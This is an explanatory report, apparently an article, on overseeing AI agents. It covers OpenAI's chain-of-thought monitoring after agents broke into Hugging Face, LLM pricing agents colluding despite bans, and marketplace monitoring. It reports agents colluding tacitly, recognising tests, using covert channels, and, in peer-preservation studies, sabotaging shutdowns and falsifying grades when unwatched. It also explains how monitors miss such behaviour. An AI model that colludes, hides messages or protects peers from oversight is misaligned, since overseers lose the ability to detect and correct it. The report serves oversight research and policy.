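OpenAI had already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of unwanted intentions. It had mostly monitored agents that wrote code inside the company rather than research experiments. It has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every experiment where a model can use tools. The monitors also examine the agents' actions.

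OpenAI wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the experiment. This reverses the practice in June, when tests apparently continued unless staff had a reason to stop them. If OpenAI had applied this timetable to the 19 July alert, it would have paused the tests after about an hour instead of five and a half.

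OpenAI is also adding sensors to its computers, common monitoring across its research systems, and tripwires. When it published the report, it was still developing other changes, including tools to halt all tests of a given type at once and an automatic stop if nobody answers an alert. It is writing rules for when staff must escalate problems, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

According to OpenAI, its new chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour with hindsight, and the next group of agents may not write about a message board so openly. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms. If false alarms are common, staff will be under pressure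 to dismiss alerts quickly.

Reading the agents' reasoning may also become less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested its newer model, Astra, and found that its chain of thought can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI may have to rely more on sensors that monitor the network and shared servers, because they don't depend on what an agent writes about its plans.

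## Tests of rules and monitors against price collusion

OpenAI ran all the agents in its tests, so it could read their reasoning and stop the tests. Competing shops run their pricing agents separately, so customers depend on competition law and on outsiders who can tell collusion from ordinary pricing. In 2026, researchers used simulated markets to test written bans, automatic fines and monitoring of agents' reasoning. One group also wants agents to pass a test before companies let them set prices.

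### Why high prices alone are usually legal

American and European competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, though the European rules also cover "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a full agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper by researchers at Mila, IBM Research and Tara Research, says authorities could readily prosecute a case in which two companies' agents agree by email to raise prices, because the emails are direct evidence of a conspiracy.

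If two agents never exchange a message, and each checks the other's price every morning and follows any increase, the authorities have no agreement to prosecute. People can do this too, as when a petrol station matches the prices of the one across the street.

*Position* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove. If agents can sustain it easily, that reason no longer applies. The opposing view is that a ban for agents would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may legally watch a competitor's prices and respond. The ban would also be hard to write, because shops need to consider their competitors' prices in order to compete.

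Carrying out a price agreement through software doesn't protect the people who made it. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a 2016 British case in which two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon had programmed their software to undercut everyone except each other. When the software malfunctioned, employees at one company complained to the other by email, which made the arrangement explicit. Two agents that reached the same arrangement by watching prices might never write such an email.

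### New cases and laws

The main American cases concern software that competitors share. In the dispute over RealPage's rent-setting software, the Justice Department argued that competitors who knowingly pool private data in an algorithm and rely on that algorithm are fixing prices, even if it only recommends them. Under this theory, the department doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that a settlement in November 2025 barred RealPage from using detailed, real-time pricing data. In 2026, Daniel Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that companies and individuals who collude through such tools could also face criminal charges.

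According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a federal court let a group of states pursue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

California's Assembly Bill 325, a 2025 law, protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Seattle and San Francisco have banned algorithmic pricing tools in housing, and New York has passed a similar law that opponents are challenging. Arman Oruc, a lawyer interviewed in Goodwin's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*, objects that choosing a good product isn't collusion and points out that nobody in these cases has accused one defendant of phoning another.

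Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the European Commission has made algorithmic pricing an enforcement priority. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors already cover it. Britain's competition authority has warned about "agentic collusion", in which dealings between competitors' agents weaken competition. It has also warned about algorithms that respond so predictably that rivals can coordinate with them.

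Companies can't expect to escape liability by blaming the agent. In *Agentic AI*, Prompers, Ford and Plötz expect regulators to ask whether a business could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. But most of this enforcement still starts from something people did, such as making an agreement or sharing private data. Two shops that buy separate agents and give them only public prices have done neither. The housing bans avoid this problem by prohibiting the tool, but they cover only one industry.

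### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. *Position* tested this in the two-seller market from the earlier pricing experiments, where the competitive price is $1.47 and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. It tested each set of instructions on a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, in 20 runs of 300 rounds each, and also tried some of the instructions on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

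The last column below shows what percentage of the extra profit from perfect collusion the sellers obtained. It is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit.

| Model and instructions | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| DeepSeek: collude | $1.78 | 61% |
| DeepSeek: maximise profit, don't collude | $1.90 | 19% |
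| DeepSeek: the same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit | $1.55 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4: maximise profit, don't collude | $1.47 | 0% |

DeepSeek agents told not to collude charged more on average than agents told to collude. *Position* presents this as evidence that collusion persists despite a ban. The prices were bad for customers, but the profits suggest mostly poor pricing rather than collusion. Two sellers that both always charged $1.90 would each earn about $33.70 per round, close to the monopoly profit. These agents earned $24.44, so they must often have charged very different prices or far too much. Their 19% share of the extra profit is also uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.

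GPT-5.4 obeyed the ban and charged the competitive price. A company with a capable model might therefore prevent price collusion with a one-sentence ban, at least in this game.

Warnings about surveillance had less effect. When the researchers told DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, the agents' share of the extra profit fell from 44% to 28%. The share stayed at 44% when the warning said that their thoughts were being monitored instead. The drop could be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs.

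The researchers also had another copy of the model impose fines. With two sellers, the share fell only to 39%, and with three sellers, it rose from 15% to 31%. But the fining agent had instructions to intervene as little as possible, and it took only 3% to 4% of the sellers' profits.

### A public schedule of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger fines under rules that the firms could see. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. The main danger was that each firm would leave one product to the other, as in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the experiment that the study set out to replicate.

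The numbers from that earlier experiment show why this is tempting. Each product sells for

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total output of the two firms. Each firm has one product that costs it $40 a unit and another that costs it $50. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is $63.33, and each earns $1,444 per round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Dividing the market is worth an extra $356 per round to each firm.

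The researchers' remedy is a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another:

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Starting point | None |
| Warning | A program detects signs of collusion | A public notice |
| Fined | The signs continue | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
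| Suspended | The signs persist for long enough | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credited | A fined firm earns and spends credit for better behaviour | A lower fine, and a way back to Active |

The detection program, which doesn't use a language model, checks whether the firms change output in the same direction at once, whether their outputs stay unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product. A second program imposes only penalties that the graph allows, and logs each one. Before every round, the firms get a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover. Apart from suspensions, the programs never change what a firm decides to produce.

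The fines don't require the agents to care about the law. Collusion stops paying if

p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected size and G is the gain from colluding. If the gain is $356 and the chance is one half, the penalty has to be at least $712. A fine of 35% of $1,800 is $630, which isn't enough, but the next level of 75% is $1,350. Raising the fine for repeated violations can therefore deter a firm that would accept the first fine as a cost of doing business.

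Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph against two alternatives, having no rules and having a written ban on collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had divided the market compared with normal competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
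|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The graph lowered the average rating for all six pairs of models. The written ban lowered the rating for two Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. GPT-5.4's compliance in the pricing game is therefore weak evidence that a ban would work with other models or in other markets.

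Publishing the penalties didn't by itself deter the agents. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had no penalty or other intervention. The first sanction came around the fifth round. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from telling the firms every round what to fix.

A bigger weakness is that the detection program penalises the same patterns that the researchers use to measure success. A firm that spreads its output across both products avoids fines and gets a better rating, whether or not customers pay less. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the numbers above, that split gives a price of $57.50, lower than the competitive price of $63.33, but it would count as severe collusion on the rating scale. Total profits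 were 16% lower with the graph than with no rules, which could be due to lower prices, the fines, or both.

The graph also needs an operator that can see every firm's output and take its profits. An online marketplace could require sellers to accept this, but a competition authority would probably need new powers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They also acknowledge that their market had only two firms, which couldn't message each other.

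### A test before agents may set prices

*Position* proposes requiring companies to show that an agent competes before they let it set prices. Regulators would assume that agents with step-by-step reasoning collude unless tests show otherwise. The paper outlines principles for certifying agents but does not provide a finished test.

The test would measure an agent's prices and profits and ignore its stated reasons. It needs both measurements because DeepSeek agents whose instructions included a definition of a cartel earned almost exactly the competitive profit while charging customers $2.07, so they would pass a test of profits alone. The test would also pit the agent against different opponents, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. Regulators would keep the test questions off the public internet and replace them often.

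Any change to a model or its instructions would void its certificate. This is sensible, given how much small changes in wording affected the earlier pricing agents, but it means a lot of testing. Each average in the DeepSeek experiments took 12,000 pricing decisions (20 runs of 300 rounds with two agents). A test against five kinds of opponents at three price levels would take 180,000, and a shop that rewrote its instructions every month would need 12 such tests a year. A broad certificate for a model in many uses would require less testing but provide less information about any one shop.

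Critics could call this premature while models are changing so quickly, and prefer to monitor agents in use and punish violations later. *Position* replies that later punishment only works if violations leave evidence. The paper is less convincing on the objection that simulated markets exaggerate the danger. It argues that they probably understate it, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make coordination easier. But when the researchers added a third seller, the agents' share of the extra profit fell from 44% to 15%, and many real markets have more than three sellers.

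A pricing agent could also cheat by competing during certification and colluding afterwards, as *Position* warns. Volkswagen did something similar between 2009 and 2015, when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena have already worked out that they were in a simulation. *Position* suggests looking inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, but doesn't show that this would work for pricing agents.

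The researchers did get agents to compete by using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it reasons. They collected examples of reasoning that had preceded higher or lower profits, calculated how the model's internal activity differed between the two groups, and added or subtracted this difference as the model reasoned. Strong steering towards competition lowered the average price to $1.49 and the share of the extra profit to 1%. The method also worked on most of the Qwen models they tried. Steering only one of three sellers, however, had no clear effect on prices.

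Steering in the opposite direction gave the sellers 78% of the extra profit, more than instructing them to collude did. A company could therefore turn a certified agent into an effective colluder by reversing one number, and an inspector who checked only the instructions wouldn't notice.

### When honest reasoning doesn't help

Reading a pricing agent's reasoning may not reveal that it is colluding. For example, an agent might write, "My competitor charges $1.80, and I sold 41 units at the same price. If I cut my price, it will probably cut its price too. I'll stay at $1.80." All of this could be true and could be the real reason for the decision, and a careful human manager might write the same thing. The price is too high only because the other seller is reasoning in the same way, which can happen without either agent mentioning collusion.

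The steering experiment provides some evidence for this problem. *Position* used a language model to judge whether each agent's reasoning looked collusive. The average probability the model gave stayed between 32% and 35%, whether the agents were competing or earning most of a cartel's profits. Seven different models did no better as judges. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama-3.3-70B gave the most competitive agents a higher average suspicion score (7.6) than the most collusive ones (3.2).

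This shows that a model's prices can change without its reasoning looking any more or less collusive. It doesn't show that this happens often, because the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly. One judge's average suspicion score did rise, from 3.4 to 6.4, when agents were explicitly instructed to collude. Monitoring may catch an agent that says it is following a plan to collude, but miss one that gives ordinary-sounding reasons for keeping prices high.

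Lee and Park (2026) asked in *Faithful yet Collusive* whether agents that describe their reasoning accurately are less likely to collude. They tested nine models in the same kind of market with two sellers, and eight of those models with three sellers as well. They measured accuracy by comparing the factors an agent said influenced its decisions with the factors that statistically predicted them. For example, if an agent says it responds to its competitor's price, changes in that price should help predict the agent's own price.

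These are some of their results with two sellers. A collusion score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A negative score means the sellers earned less than competitive profits.

| Model | Collusion score | Accuracy of stated reasoning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 |
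| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

Across all nine models, how accurately a model described its reasoning had no clear relationship to how much it colluded. GPT-5 described its reasoning most accurately, yet it earned more than half of the extra profit available from collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded almost perfectly, but it was about as accurate as Llama, which earned less than it would have under normal competition. A regulator who investigated only agents that described their reasoning inaccurately would have missed GPT-5.

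The claim in the paper's subtitle that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect collusion" is stronger than the results support. Lee and Park also report that the Claude models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so a regulator who read their reasoning could have identified the coordination. The results show that accurate reasoning doesn't prove that an agent isn't colluding, and that an authority also needs to look at prices.

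Their measure of intentions is also crude. An agent's price counts as cooperative if it is above the competitor's last price, competitive if below, and neutral if about the same. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price in every round would therefore count as neutral, even though that price maximizes their joint profit.

### What prices can reveal

Competition authorities can also look for suspicious patterns in market data, a method called screening. Screening doesn't depend on what agents write, and it can cover agents from many companies. Some screens flag prices that move together or vary unusually little. Lee and Park suggest checking whether prices stay above the competitive level and whether profit margins are higher in markets with fewer sellers. The detection program in the governance graph is also a simple screen, but it checks output instead of prices.

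Sellers can behave alike without colluding, for example when their costs change at the same time. Suppose two independent shops sell drinks in the two-seller market described above, and their supplier raises its price from $1.00 to $1.20. The competitive price rises from $1.47 to about $1.65, so both shops raise their prices by 18 cents in the same week, and a screen for joint price increases flags them. If the old competitive price is still used as the baseline, they also seem to have moved more than a third of the way to the monopoly price.

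The investigator could clear them with cost data, because each shop's margin has fallen from 47 cents to 45. If the supplier later returned to $1.00 and both shops stayed at $1.65, the investigator would have more reason to suspect them. Even then, the shops might be slow to cut prices, or demand might have risen. An outsider often doesn't know what a company pays its suppliers, and two companies can share a cost that doesn't appear in any public record.

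Lee and Park acknowledge that their statistical test assumes no hidden common cause is moving both sellers' prices. Simulations mostly avoid such causes, and Lee and Park could defend the assumption because costs in their market never changed and they had recorded everything the agents saw. In a real market, the same test could wrongly indicate that one shop is following another's prices when both are responding to the price of sugar.

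Even an accurate screen raises many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets have a cartel, and a screen catches 80% of the cartels but also flags 5% of the other markets. It flags 16 markets with cartels and 49 without, so about three out of four alarms are false. Automatic fines based on this screen would mostly fall on innocent companies.

An authority could use a screen to decide where to look, then ask the companies for their agents' instructions and logs. It could also run copies of the agents in a test market and see how they respond to a competitor's price cut, as Tran and Yu did. Lee and Park recommend a similar test, but warn that it needs more computing power and may fail if an agent recognises the test. If the test showed that two agents punish each other's price cuts, the authority would have good evidence of tacit collusion, but it might still have no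 case under laws that require an agreement.

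## What monitoring a network of agents would require

To test whether sellers punish a price cut, an investigator needs to know only which agent set which price. Overseeing agents that also buy, delegate and pay requires more information, such as whose money an agent is spending and who told it to spend it. When the agents belong to different companies, no single company has all this information. Two recent proposals describe how companies could collect and act on it.

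### Two proposals

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire each other for the skills they lack. For example, one agent could find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them to produce a financial report that none could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what they can do together.

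They want to confine agents to governed markets with limited connections to the outside economy, and to protect those markets with four layers of safeguards:

- market rules, including verified identities, reputations, tamper-proof records and circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading automatically
- minimum safety standards for each agent
- monitoring by people and software
- laws on liability, insurance and concentration of power

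Any of these layers could fail. If each stopped 90% of harmful dealings and the layers failed independently, only one dealing in 10,000 would get past all four. If they all relied on the same AI model and shared its blind spots, as many as one in ten could get through.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) ask who can apply each safeguard. When companies' agents trade under shared rules, each company controls its own agents. A shared agreement sets out what the companies owe each other, including who pays when something goes wrong. Shared infrastructure, such as an identity register, enforces the rules that software can enforce. Aviation works similarly, since a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators but follows one set of international rules.

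Because companies can profit from collusion, Reid and colleagues want the agreement to require monitoring for it instead of leaving this to each company.

### One order, three companies

Companies rarely connect their agents like this yet. Reid and colleagues spoke to people in industry in mid-2026 and found few systems in which agents coordinate by design. One company's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still respond on the suppliers' behalf. The following example is therefore invented.

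A hotel needs 40 mattresses by 1 June, and its manager lets the hotel's purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The agent finds a mattress maker on an online marketplace and orders from the maker's agent for $18,000. The maker's agent then pays a haulier's agent $900 to deliver the mattresses. The table below shows how the two proposals might apply to this order, and its last column gives one way the companies could agree to divide liability.

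| Step | What to record | Who can see it | Who may stop it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager instructs the hotel's agent | Who gave the instruction, what to buy, the $20,000 limit and its expiry date | The hotel; the maker sees only proof that the agent may buy | The manager | The hotel, for its agent's purchases |
| Hotel's agent orders from the maker's agent | Both agents' owners, the goods, the $18,000 price and what counts as delivery | Both companies and the marketplace | Either company during a cooling-off period; the marketplace if it suspects a violation | The maker, if it breaks the agreed terms |
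| Maker's agent hires the haulier's agent | Both agents' owners, a link to the hotel's order, the $900 fee, the address and the date | The maker, the haulier and the marketplace; the hotel sees who is delivering but not the fee | The maker, until the haulier loads the goods; the marketplace | The maker to the hotel, and the haulier to the maker |
| Delivery and payment | What the haulier says it delivered, what the hotel says it received, and each payment | Each company sees its own payments; the marketplace sees them all | The hotel, by disputing the delivery before the payment clears | The maker to the hotel for missing goods; the haulier to the maker if it lost them |

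*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the manager's instruction take the form of a digital credential that an owner issues to one particular agent. In its example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set dates.

An expiry date doesn't help if the owner changes her mind before then. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. Checking again before committing would have prevented the deal, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel it.

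The hotel and the maker have to agree on what their words mean, as well as on the numbers. The hotel might take "delivery" to mean that the mattresses are carried up to the bedrooms, while the maker takes it to mean that they are left on the pavement. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agents use a shared vocabulary and that both restate the terms before they commit.

Once the maker's agent hires the haulier, the hotel depends on a company it didn't choose. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that limit how many times agents can pass a task on, or that require several people's approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the original principal for new authority. An agent can't pay compensation itself, so in practice its owner would have to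 accept the liability.

Suppose the mattresses arrive a week late, the hotel has to refund $5,000 in bookings, and the haulier's contract limits its liability to its $900 fee. If there is a firebreak at the maker, the hotel recovers $5,000 from the maker, which recovers $900 from the haulier. The maker loses $4,100, so it has a reason to choose its haulier carefully or buy insurance next time. Without the firebreak, the hotel might have to work out which company's agent caused the delay.

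Sometimes no single agent is to blame for a late delivery. The maker's agent might reasonably have allowed an extra day for packing, and the haulier's agent might reasonably have combined the delivery with another. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law already holds a company liable as a whole, and suggest something similar for groups of agents. That would be simpler for agents in a joint venture than for those of three companies that worked together on only one order. Reid and colleagues leave these legal questions to lawyers and regulators.

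Both proposals call for records that nobody can secretly alter. Each company could sign its own entries with a cryptographic key, and each entry could include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. But a signature proves only that the company made the statement, not that the statement is true. If the haulier's agent reports 40 mattresses and only 36 arrive, the log will contain the wrong number, so the hotel has to count them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an AI judge could decide when to release a payment, but the judge would need evidence from someone other than the haulier.

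These records might expose a kickback if the haulier paid part of its fee to whoever had hired it. They wouldn't expose an understanding among mattress makers' agents to keep prices high, because every entry for the hotel's order could be complete and true. An overseer has to compare many orders from many companies to find that kind of collusion.

### Finding 100 cases in a million

Suppose a marketplace handles a million interactions between agents, 100 of which are collusive. An AI monitor checks each one, catches 99% of the collusive interactions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises

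100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

so only about one alert in 102 is correct. (Price screens have the same problem with rare cartels.) Catching more of the collusion would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 cases could still raise 9,999 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,098 would take about 1,683 hours, a full day's work for 210 people.

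This monitor checks each interaction separately. Population-level monitoring also examines how the alerts are distributed. Suppose the million interactions come from 10,000 pairs of agents that each deal with each other 100 times, and one pair is responsible for all the collusion. That pair gets about 99 alerts, while an honest pair gets one on average. If the false alarms are random, the chance that even one of the 9,999 honest pairs gets ten or more is less than one in a thousand. An overseer who investigated only pairs with at least ten alerts would almost certainly find the colluding pair and no honest pairs.

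In practice, the same pairs of honest agents may set off false alarms repeatedly, for example because the monitor always flags the way they haggle. If all 9,999 false alerts came from about 100 such pairs, the overseer would have about 100 innocent pairs to investigate for each guilty one.

Colluders could also avoid standing out by using a new identity for each deal, which is one reason both proposals would link every agent to a real owner. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but an overseer who mistakes one owner's agents for independent traders could miss a pattern or see one that isn't there.

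Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for circular payments, identical prices from supposedly independent agents, and changes that many agents make at once. They want monitors to analyse these outcomes as well as messages, to catch tacit collusion too.

### What the second stage must do

After the monitor raises alerts, a second review has to separate real cases from false alarms. Having another copy of the monitor reread the same messages probably won't help much. The second review needs new evidence, such as suppliers' costs, competing offers, delivery records or the instructions companies gave their agents.

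Suppose that with this evidence the second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves about 89 true alerts and 100 false ones, so nearly half are now correct and people can investigate them properly, but the second stage also dismisses about ten real cases.

The second stage must also be able to act. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or undo its actions. If a reviewer thinks the hotel's order is suspicious, holding the payment before the lorry leaves does less harm than cancelling the order afterwards. A stop signal also has to reach every agent in the chain, since pausing the hotel's agent won't stop the haulier.

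Until the second stage finishes, only mild and reversible measures make sense, because most flagged deals are honest. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that begin with small steps, such as limiting how quickly certain agents can trade, and pause the whole market only in an emergency.

Both groups of researchers want to keep some of the levels that trigger an intervention secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But a company can't easily challenge a rule it isn't allowed to read. One compromise would be to publish the penalties and explain each decision to the company it affects, but keep the exact trigger levels secret.

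Human reviewers who approve requests all day start to trust the system and stop checking. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and mixing in cases with known answers. If reviewers catch only 6 of 20 planted violations, their approval of the other cases is weak evidence that those cases contain no violations. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may work so fast that having people check their most important actions would make the market uncompetitive.

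### Private channels and missing logs

Monitoring messages works only if the overseer knows where to find them. OpenAI's agents created a message board that the company hadn't intended, and agents from different companies could do the same. Outsiders can also get an agent to use unmonitored channels. Reid and colleagues report that the security company Zenity Labs got an agent to accept messages through Telegram. A marketplace can restrict its agents to approved connections, but it can't see what their owners' other agents say to each other elsewhere. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which is another reason to monitor prices and payments too.

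Companies may also refuse to share their logs, sometimes for good reasons. If the maker could see that the hotel was willing to pay $20,000, it would have little reason to accept $18,000. If competing makers could read each other's logs, they could collude more easily. Logs should therefore go to an overseer rather than to everyone in the market.

The logs may also contain personal information. Reid and colleagues cite research in which AI models leaked private information in about 40% of tests that involved summarising meetings, even when explicitly told to protect privacy. One remedy is to give agents codes instead of names and have separate software fill in the names for recipients who are allowed to see them. If a company keeps the same code throughout, an overseer can look for patterns without knowing which company it is. But a small market might have only one company that buys 40 mattresses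 at a time, and anyone who knows that can guess its name.

Companies can sometimes share patterns without sharing the underlying records. Reid and colleagues report that in a 2025 trial run by Swift, a network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved fraud detection without sharing customer data. But the banks all wanted to stop fraud, whereas sellers that profit from collusion have no interest in helping to detect it.

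A marketplace could admit only sellers that share their logs, but sellers might move to one without that rule. Safety checks can also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors can undercut them. Tomašev and colleagues think buyers must be able to recognise safer agents and be willing to pay more for them. Buyers may struggle to tell which agents are less likely to collude, since a hotel that pays too much for mattresses may never find out.

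### The power of the marketplace

The marketplace in the hotel example can see every price, block either company's agent and supply the evidence in a dispute. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who gained control of such central infrastructure could disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. They want several independent organisations to oversee the market, but they don't explain in detail how to keep those organisations accountable.

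A marketplace can also have the wrong incentives without anyone taking it over. With a 10% commission, it earns $1,800 from the hotel's $18,000 order. If the mattresses would have cost $15,000 in a competitive market, it would have earned $1,500. Collusion earns it an extra $300, so it has little reason to look for collusion unless customers leave or regulators intervene.

A marketplace might sell its own mattresses in competition with sellers whose logs it can read. Reid and colleagues exclude market failures from their report, so they treat a platform's own agents like any other participants. But other participants can't read everyone's logs. A separate organisation could hold the logs instead and let a public authority inspect them. This would reduce the marketplace's power but give more people access to sensitive information.

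### Would an AI monitor report another AI?

People can't read a million interactions, so other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* raises doubts about whether they would do it honestly. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers told each model about its past interactions with another AI, but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, for example by deliberately making errors or interfering with a shutdown. They did it more often when the other AI had been cooperative, and the highest rate was 99%.

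In some of the tests, a model had to grade another AI's work. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the grader sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and falsified the scores when it thought they weren't. A company that checked its monitor only in supervised tests could therefore misjudge how the monitor behaves in use.

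*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, tested five of the same models and supports both the main effect and the influence of past cooperation. It also found no significant difference between how the models treated an AI that might be shut down and how they treated a human employee who might be fired. The models may therefore be reluctant to harm any colleague, rather than especially loyal to other AIs.

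The marketplace gets a false report either way, but the fix may depend on the reason. If monitors misreport to protect agents they have worked with, it might help to use monitors that have never worked with the agent they are checking. The marketplace could also ask a monitor only what the agent did, without saying how the answer will affect the agent. Both precautions would need testing.

AI monitors can also be too lenient towards their own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models judged an action they had just produced with how they judged the same action when a user presented it in a new conversation. The models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when they had just produced it. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions.

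When a model rated code in a new conversation, it scored working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't by itself cause the bias, so starting a new conversation may help even if the same model does the checking.

Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker or absent when models judged actions by other models or humans. A marketplace's monitor should therefore show less of this bias than the maker's agent would when checking its own order. But companies often test monitors on examples the monitors didn't produce, which can make them look more reliable than they will be when checking their own work.

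A monitor may favour its own model's work without being biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's because they are better. To separate bias from quality, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers. Models favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they were bad at, and reasoning for longer before judging reduced this. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning, but they measured bias in how a model rates a single action rather than in which of several answers it prefers.

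A lenient monitor could be hard to notice. If the monitor in the earlier calculation started to ignore half of the collusion, the number of true alerts would fall from 99 to about 50, but the total number of alerts would fall only from 10,098 to 10,049, which would look like an ordinary daily fluctuation. To detect the leniency, the marketplace would have to plant collusive interactions among the real ones and count how many the monitor reports. It should also vary whether the monitor's inputs suggest that people are watching.

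### What exists now

Companies already use parts of these proposals, and researchers have tested others. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

| Measure | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling shops and banks that an agent is making a payment | In use; Mastercard launched such a service in Australia in January |
| Automatically monitoring agents' reasoning and actions inside one company | In use at OpenAI, which is still extending it |
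| Sharing fraud patterns without customer data | Thirteen banks tried it in 2025 |
| Warnings and fines under a public schedule | Researchers have tested it in simulated markets |
| Digital credentials for agents | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials |
| Signed logs that connect several companies | Proposed, using existing cryptography |
| Reputation systems that resist fake identities and reward honest criticism | No system in use does both |
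| Emergency stops across several marketplaces | Proposed; stock exchanges have similar systems |
| Liability firebreaks, deposits that misbehaving agents lose, and insurance priced by risk | Proposed |

The Mastercard and bank examples come from Reid and colleagues, who also describe the gaps in credentials, reputation systems and emergency stops. A single platform can already remove an agent. The AI Village, for example, eventually banned OpenAI's o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but the ban applied only there. Stopping agents on many platforms at once would require the operators to coordinate, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered such a stop.

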